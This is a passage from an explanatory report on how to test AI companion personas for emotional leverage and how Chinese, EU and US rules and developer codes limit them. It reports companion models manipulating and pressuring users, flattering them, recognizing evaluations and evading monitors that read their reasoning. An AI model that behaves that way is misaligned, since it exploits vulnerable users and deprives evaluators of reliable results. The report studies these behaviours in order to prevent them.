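Purchase intentions are a weak substitute for actual spending. Akbulut and colleagues let participants put part of a study bonus toward a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The organizations and products were fictitious, but participants thought they were giving up real money. A paired test could do the same and return the money afterwards. Asking people a week later whether they still want the purchase would help distinguish a decision they endorse from one they made to please the persona.

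### Simulated users and automated graders

Testing on simulated users is cheap and harms no one, but they may not behave like people. In the DeepMind studies, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation. A simulated widower's decision to renew is even weaker evidence, since it is only one language model's prediction of what a widower would do.

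The best way to test for targeted emotional leverage is to run thousands of simulated conversations, find the chat histories and requests that lead the persona to put the most pressure on the user, and then test those on people. Volunteers could also donate real chat histories, with identifying details removed, to make the simulated users more realistic.

Automated graders also make errors. Suppose that 30% of the tailored persona's replies and 20% of the neutral one's contain emotional pressure. A grader that catches 80% of such replies and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 31% and 24% of replies, shrinking a 10-point difference to 7. A grader that mistakes warmth for pressure can do more damage by creating a difference where none exists. If both personas used pressure in 20% of replies, but the grader wrongly flagged 20% of the tailored persona's harmless replies and 10% of the neutral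 one's, it would show a difference of 8 points.

To check a grader model, developers should have people label a random sample of each persona's replies without knowing which persona wrote them, then publish the grader's error rates for each persona. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human annotations to check their grader. They had validated it only on policy conversations, so they didn't use it to count tactics in conversations on the other subjects. Using several graders also helps, but they should be independent of the models under test. Kwok and colleagues used three graders, all of which were among the four models in their main experiments. Where possible, the main outcome should be one that needs no grader, such as whether a person spent money.

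### Ethical limits on human trials

The most important cases are the hardest to study because researchers can't ethically make a lonely person dependent on an AI and then exploit the attachment. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and told participants about the hidden goals afterwards. They acknowledge that their results may underestimate manipulation when more is at stake.

A paired test can use small, reversible stakes. Participants could agree in advance that the AI may try to influence them, without learning when or how. An independent ethics board should approve the plan, and researchers should exclude people in acute grief unless the study could benefit them directly. Afterwards, the researchers should explain what the persona did, refund any money and check on participants some weeks later, because someone who has grown attached to a persona may be upset to learn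 that it was part of a test.

Such a trial still can't show what happens when a user has known a companion for years. Developers can best study that case by removing pressure instead of adding it. If a companion app already pleads with departing users, its developer could turn the pleas off for a random half of those who agree to take part. If an app sells things through its characters, its developer could have a plain assistant present the offer to a random half of participants. Comparing the two halves would measure the leverage in the real product without putting more pressure on any participant.

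### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to excerpts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

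A paired test would be easy for a model to recognize, although these findings aren't specific to emotional leverage. An invented widower with a tidy life story who gets a sales offer in his sixth message doesn't look much like a real customer. Comparing two personas doesn't solve this, because a model that recognizes the test and behaves well in both conditions produces a leverage gap of zero.

Developers can make the test more realistic by using donated histories, with their typos and abandoned topics, and by placing the request among ordinary tasks. They can then ask another model to tell the test conversations from real ones, and revise the test conversations until that model does little better than chance. They should also report results separately for conversations in which the tested model's reasoning mentions a test. This misses any suspicions the model doesn't write down, and Mowshowitz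 argues that GPT-6 Astra also recognized tests without saying so. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The strongest check is to compare test results with behavior in the live product, where the users and their purchases are real. Developers can do this with trials that remove pressure for a random half of consenting users, because the model has no artificial scenario to recognize. These trials can happen only after release, so a developer could first offer the persona to a small group, turn off purchases for people at high risk, and expand access only if the live results match the laboratory results.

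## What limits do laws and developers set on tailored personas?

If a test shows that a persona exploits a user's attachment, the developer has to change it only if an enforceable rule requires it. Most current rules require companies to tell users that they are talking to software, to protect minors, or to respond when someone mentions suicide. Few restrict how a company may adapt a persona to one person. China's new rules and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI come closest, but both leave companies a lot of discretion.

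### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Article 2 excludes customer service, work assistants and educational tools, as long as they don't involve such interaction, according to a full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

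Article 8 bans providers from pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users to unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful interests. Both bans apply whatever the method, so a company that adjusted an AI companion's tone to keep one lonely user talking could break them. But both seem to require harm. If a simulated wife's voice gets a widower to renew a film subscription he can afford and will use, his decision may be reasonable, and the company could argue that Article 8 doesn't apply.

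Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, and it requires no proof of harm. An investigator could look for such a goal in a company's plans and targets, but would find none if a persona had gradually adapted to a user without anyone intending it.

The most precise rule, Article 19, covers how users end a conversation. When a user asks to exit through a button, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to prevent the user from leaving. Many of the pleas for users to stay that researchers recorded in popular companion apps would probably break this rule, and an inspector could check for them with a new account. The rule is less clear on whether a casual "I should get some sleep" counts as a request to exit.

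Article 18 requires providers to tell users they are dealing with AI, and to show extra pop-ups to anyone who seems dependent. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists a reminder every two hours among the measures for dependent users, but the translated text applies this to everyone who uses a service continuously for that long.

Under the data rules, providers need consent or another legal basis to give chats to third parties, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. They must also let users copy and delete their chats. But Article 16 doesn't restrict how a companion uses this information in conversation, for example by mentioning a user's divorce when she tries to cancel.

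### What changed between the draft and the final text

China had released a draft in December 2025. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) and Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe its contents, which differ from the final rules in several ways:

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating an elderly user's relatives | Banned, along with specific acquaintances | No ban |
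| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| A user who expresses an intention to commit suicide | A human takes over the chat, and the provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Easy exit | Required of "emotional companionship services" | Required of every service covered |
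| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

The ban on simulating relatives would have applied directly to tailored personas. An 80-year-old could not have used a service that imitated her late husband, however clearly it was labeled. The final Article 15 instead requires providers to guide elderly users toward healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and respond promptly when they ask for help. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), a Chinese report on the rules taking effect, notes that they encourage companionship services for the elderly but does not explain why the ban was dropped. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a detailed commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, does not explain it either. One plausible reason is that the ban would have blocked some of the products the government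 wants to encourage. It would also have treated every elderly person as unable to choose for themselves.

Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that the human takeover could make a crisis worse, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation the user thought was private.

For minors, the final rules are stricter than the draft. They ban virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other service the Measures cover, and guardians must be able to block particular characters and limit spending. Chinese media had reported in 2025 that a companion app had led a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people.

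### Gaps in coverage and enforcement

The Measures give special protection based only on age, so a 40-year-old who lost his wife last month gets no more protection than any other adult. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize this approach as too crude and point out that Vietnam's AI law also protects people who lack legal capacity from having their weaknesses exploited. They propose borrowing a rule from finance, where firms must check that an investment suits a customer. Before offering a customized partner or highly immersive role-play, a provider would assess the user's age, understanding and mental state, then limit features accordingly. Users could challenge the result.

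Such a check would identify many people the current rules miss. It would also give the company a list of its most fragile users, who may be the easiest to exploit. 董 and 汪 would ban companies from using the results for commercial profiling or pricing, but outsiders would struggle to verify compliance.

Singer and Sheehan also find the term "emotional interaction" too vague, because a general chatbot may comfort someone one minute and fix a spreadsheet the next. They describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing to judge each conversation separately, counting it as emotional if it meets two of three conditions: the system is actively recognizing the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style." A voice assistant that detected sadness and adjusted its replies would count even if it didn't sound especially sympathetic. This test would bring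 replies tailored to a user's emotions under the rules, but companies could avoid it by turning emotion recognition off and keeping a warm manner for everyone.

Providers have to submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The required topics include training data, crisis response, complaints and time spent on the service. They don't specifically include testing whether a persona gets users who are attached to it to do things they would refuse a stranger.

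A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), rising to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's health or endangers their life. These fines would be negligible for a company the size of ByteDance. Regulators can also order the company to stop the service, which would cost it far more, and other laws may carry their own penalties.

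### Whose face and voice it is

A second set of Chinese rules, still a draft when consultation closed on May 6, 2026, covers "digital humans", virtual figures that imitate human appearance and may have a voice or personality. 段 and colleagues explain that this draft regulates whose identity an AI appears under, while the Measures regulate how an AI interacts with people. A company would need a person's separate consent to model them from sensitive personal information, and would have to remove the digital human if that person withdrew consent. The draft also regulates the use of dead people's likenesses.

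CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) notes that the draft also places duties on people who use such services to make or publish content. This matters for griefbots because relatives often build them. CTILS criticizes the draft for treating large and small platforms alike.

The Star's *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'* (2026) reports that a family asked the Chinese company Super Brain to recreate a man who had died in a car accident. His mother spoke to the avatar and believed she was on a video call with her son. Super Brain's Zhang called this a "well-intentioned lie" and said the company always gets consent from the family of the deceased.

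That consent came from people who wanted to influence the mother, not from the mother herself. GDN Online reports that the draft would require digital humans to carry a prominent label. A label would have ended this deception, but it wouldn't limit what a labeled digital son could ask of his mother.

### The European Union's harm threshold

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behavior and the same standard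 of harm.

A companion that persuaded an isolated pensioner to hand over his savings could easily meet these conditions. A voice that sells the widower a $96 subscription probably wouldn't, even if he would have refused the same offer from a stranger. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so years of small purchases might count, and the company need not intend the harm. But the word "purposefully" leaves room for dispute over whether a persona that learned a manipulative habit by itself meets the conditions.

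Grief isn't on the Act's list of vulnerabilities. Lawyers could argue that a recent widower is in a specific social situation, although the preamble's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. 董 and 汪 read the Act as covering psychological fragility that results from social or economic disadvantage, but that reading would still exclude a prosperous widower.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so this duty doesn't cover a companion that infers from someone's messages that he is lonely. In April 2026, 段 and colleagues reported that some members of the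 European Parliament were pushing to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would bring stricter duties.

The Act's penalties are much larger than China's. A company that breaks the ban on manipulation can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban's threshold for harm is high, so few tailored personas are likely to meet it.

### Data protection in Italy

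Data protection law can also limit tailoring, because a company can't adapt a persona to someone without using information about them. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million after finding that the company had not properly established a legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age checks.

The authority based its decision on the European rule that a company must have a lawful purpose for each use of personal data, not on Replika's affectionate manner. Remembering a bereavement to avoid tactless remarks is one purpose, and choosing the best moment to offer an upgrade is another. A regulator could therefore challenge the second without proving that anyone suffered significant harm.

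### American state laws

California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. According to 董 and 汪, New York's 2025 law identifies companions by personalized memory, unprompted emotional engagement and continuing dialogue. Both definitions fit tailored personas quite well.

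The duties that California and New York impose on operators of companion chatbots have little to do with tailoring. In California, an operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. It must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break every three hours, and protect them from sexual material. New York requires crisis procedures and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. A company can meet all these duties and still train its companion to find the appeal that works best on each adult. Earlier versions of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that provision.

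California also lets people sue for damages if a violation injures them. Singer and Sheehan contrast this with China's approach, in which officials prescribe safety features and supervise companies directly. Companies in California have more freedom to choose their own safeguards but risk paying damages if these fail. Neither approach had been tested at scale when Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026.

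The comparative study *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) attributes the difference between American and Chinese rules to their assumptions about users. American laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene mainly to prevent self-harm, whereas China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product.

Ordinary product liability could go further than these statutes. 段 and colleagues note that in the Florida case over Sewell Setzer's death, the judge let the family pursue claims about the app's design, as distinct from the ideas its characters expressed. A court might treat a combination of long memory, romantic attention and pleas for the user to stay as a design defect, but the case settled without resolving that question.

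### What developers promise

The large AI companies publish rules for their own models, and some address emotional leverage more directly than any law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude bars the model from exploiting psychological weaknesses and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Suppose the widower's assistant brings up his Sunday film nights with his wife to sell him a subscription. The memory is accurate but has no bearing on the price, so the appeal would break the rule.

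Businesses that build products on Claude can give it another name and personality. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, they can't have it manipulate users against their interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A companion app could present Claude as a devoted friend called Daniel, but it couldn't have Daniel invent an emergency to stop someone from leaving.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2025, the company added a section telling its models to support users' connections with other people, even when a user regards the model as a companion. That December, it added rules for teenagers that prohibit romantic role-play. Both additions address a persona's effect on the rest of the user's life, which the American state laws mostly do not cover.

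Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and requires models to accept being shut down. The shutdown requirement would help if a model resisted withdrawal, but not if users who were attached to the model campaigned to keep it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

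None of these documents is a law, and a developer can rewrite its own rules. It can also train its models to follow them and fail, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. The rules have some legal force where a company includes them in contracts with its business customers, and American regulators can act against a company that misleads the public about its product. The developer of a companion app built on an openly released model may have made no such promises.

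The companion company Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats in November 2025, after families had sued it. Outsiders can easily check a limit like this, but not a general commitment to users' well-being. In the farewell audit, five of the six popular apps pleaded with or pressured users who tried to leave.

### A fixed character, with a record of changes

Developers could restrict tailoring itself by offering only stable personas, whose temper, affection and willingness to disagree are the same for everyone.

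This is technically feasible, because the steering method from the month-long trial of warmer and colder models kept a model's manner nearly constant even when simulated users asked for a different one.

A fixed character may suit some people badly, such as a shy user who needs more encouragement than most. It can also be too warm. The warm models in the trial made people more attached without adapting their warmth to anyone, so a developer would have to cap affection as well. A company could get around the limit by writing 50 fixed characters and steering each user to the one that keeps them talking longest, so the rule should also cover how the company matches people with characters.

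A record of tailoring would help detect this. The system would log each change to the persona, the information used to make it, and whether the user, the company or an automatic process made it. One entry might read: "More affectionate since March 3; automatic; user stayed longer after affectionate replies." The user could reverse the change, and an auditor could search thousands of such records for other changes made for the same reason.

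China's rules require providers to keep logs, but not to explain how a persona changed. Such changes are hard to explain partly because a language model may change its manner in response to something in its notes without anyone choosing the change, and the system's later explanation might be wrong. A more reliable method is to save the notes and the model version, then compare the model's replies to the same message with and without the notes. Researchers used a similar method to measure how profiles affected sycophancy.

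The record would be an intimate file on the user, so keeping it creates a new risk. Companies could reduce that risk by storing the record on the user's device or deleting old entries. Another problem is that they might fill it with phrases like "improved experience", which would be useless to an auditor.

### Keeping the persona out of sales

Requiring the system to switch to a plain mode before any payment, without the persona's voice, name or affection, could limit sales pressure. The plain mode costs little to build because it can use the same model. A company could still undermine the requirement by making the plain mode slow and unhelpful, or by having the persona complain about being replaced.

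People can still be influenced in plain mode. In the Harborview experiment, the plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most, although participants weren't attached to any of the assistants. Nobody has tested whether plain mode weakens a persona's influence on people who have used that persona for months.

A narrower rule would stop companies from selling anything through the likeness of someone the user loves. The simulated wife's voice could talk about films but not recommend a paid plan, so the film company would have to make its offer some other way. China's draft on digital humans would require the consent of the person depicted, but a rule on selling would apply even with that consent, since it doesn't cover advertising.

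Free griefbots funded by advertising would lose income, and some mourners might be unable to afford a paid one. Companies could also get around the rule by having the persona tell stories that feature a product, or by using a voice that only resembles the wife's. The rule would have to cover payments for mentions as well as open advertisements. It should also cover renewals of the service, since a simulated relative's plea not to be switched off may be the most effective sales pitch it could make.

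Researchers haven't measured how much a loved one's voice increases sales when the listener knows it is artificial, but the rule is reasonable either way. If the voice has no effect, the company loses little by using a different one. If it has a large effect, the customer has good reason to want it kept out of sales.

Companies could keep information about users' emotional attachments out of persuasion. The system would mark memories of bereavement, loneliness or love for the persona. It could use them to comfort the user or avoid a tactless remark, but not when recommending a purchase or when the user says goodbye. Personal information added little in the largest persuasion experiments, so honest sellers may lose little by leaving it out.

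Memories are hard to separate by purpose within one conversation because emotional disclosures can keep affecting a model's replies after the subject has changed. If the user had just been talking about her dead sister, blocking access to that memory wouldn't be enough. The system would need to make the offer in a new conversation. Even then, it could rely on clues it hadn't marked, such as the user's habit of chatting for hours every night.

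The separation can also make advice worse. For example, the system might ignore a sister's hereditary illness, which may be a good reason for the user to consider a medical test. Users could make exceptions for particular questions, provided that they, not the persona, made the request.

### Notice before withdrawal

A minimum notice period would give users time to save what they value and say goodbye before they lose a companion. Article 20 of China's Measures requires providers to announce a closure in advance where possible but doesn't specify how far in advance. Doubao gave users of its characters 12 days' notice, and Qwen gave its users about six. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT.

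Many participants in the month-long trial spent unpaid time saying goodbye, which suggests that people want the chance to do so. No study has compared short notice with long notice, so nobody knows whether three months' notice would reduce grief or prolong it. A company must also pay to run the old system during the notice period, and a bankrupt company may be unable to.

Advance notice of a withdrawal also creates a safety risk, because a harmful model stays in use longer and its users have more time to campaign for it. A rule could let a provider disable dangerous features immediately but keep the chat history available. The rule should also cover major changes of character, because otherwise a company could keep a persona's name and face, replace the model behind them, and claim that it had withdrawn nothing.

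### Do strict rules push users elsewhere?

Users who lose a companion to regulation may look for one on a service with weaker protections. After China's rules took effect, operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Those chatbots began requiring identity checks, so at least some users moved to services that were adding safeguards. News reports are less likely to cover people who switched to foreign apps or ran a model on their own computers.

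Latham & Watkins think the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. A teenager barred from a virtual boyfriend on a Chinese app might find one on a foreign service that has no crisis procedure and no way to alert a parent. Identity checks also give adults a new reason to avoid regulated services, since few people want their legal name attached to romantic conversations.

The closures harmed some adults who had relied on their companions, but the Measures did not require companies to remove companions for adults, and regulation wasn't the only pressure on companies. Sixth Tone reports that firms had already been tightening controls on their companion services because of sexual content, and that Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao two weeks before the rules took effect. Vague rules could still have contributed, because a company that can't tell whether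 a popular feature is legal may find it safer to remove it.

Xin Yanyan, interviewed for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), argues that principles need to become product designs that outsiders can audit. She also considers it an open question how far platforms should intervene before protection overrides users' autonomy.

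The objection is much weaker against limits on a company's conduct than against limits on the relationship. A woman whose companion disappears has a strong reason to look for another, but she has little reason to leave if it merely stops pleading with her at bedtime or recommending products. In one experiment, needy and coercive goodbyes made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so banning such goodbyes might even help a company keep its users.

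Some limits, such as a cap on affection, change a user's relationship with the persona. Regulators could apply these limits to new users first and let existing users keep the companion they know, as Replika did with erotic role-play in 2023. That would spare many people a loss, but it would leave the most attached users with the fewest protections.
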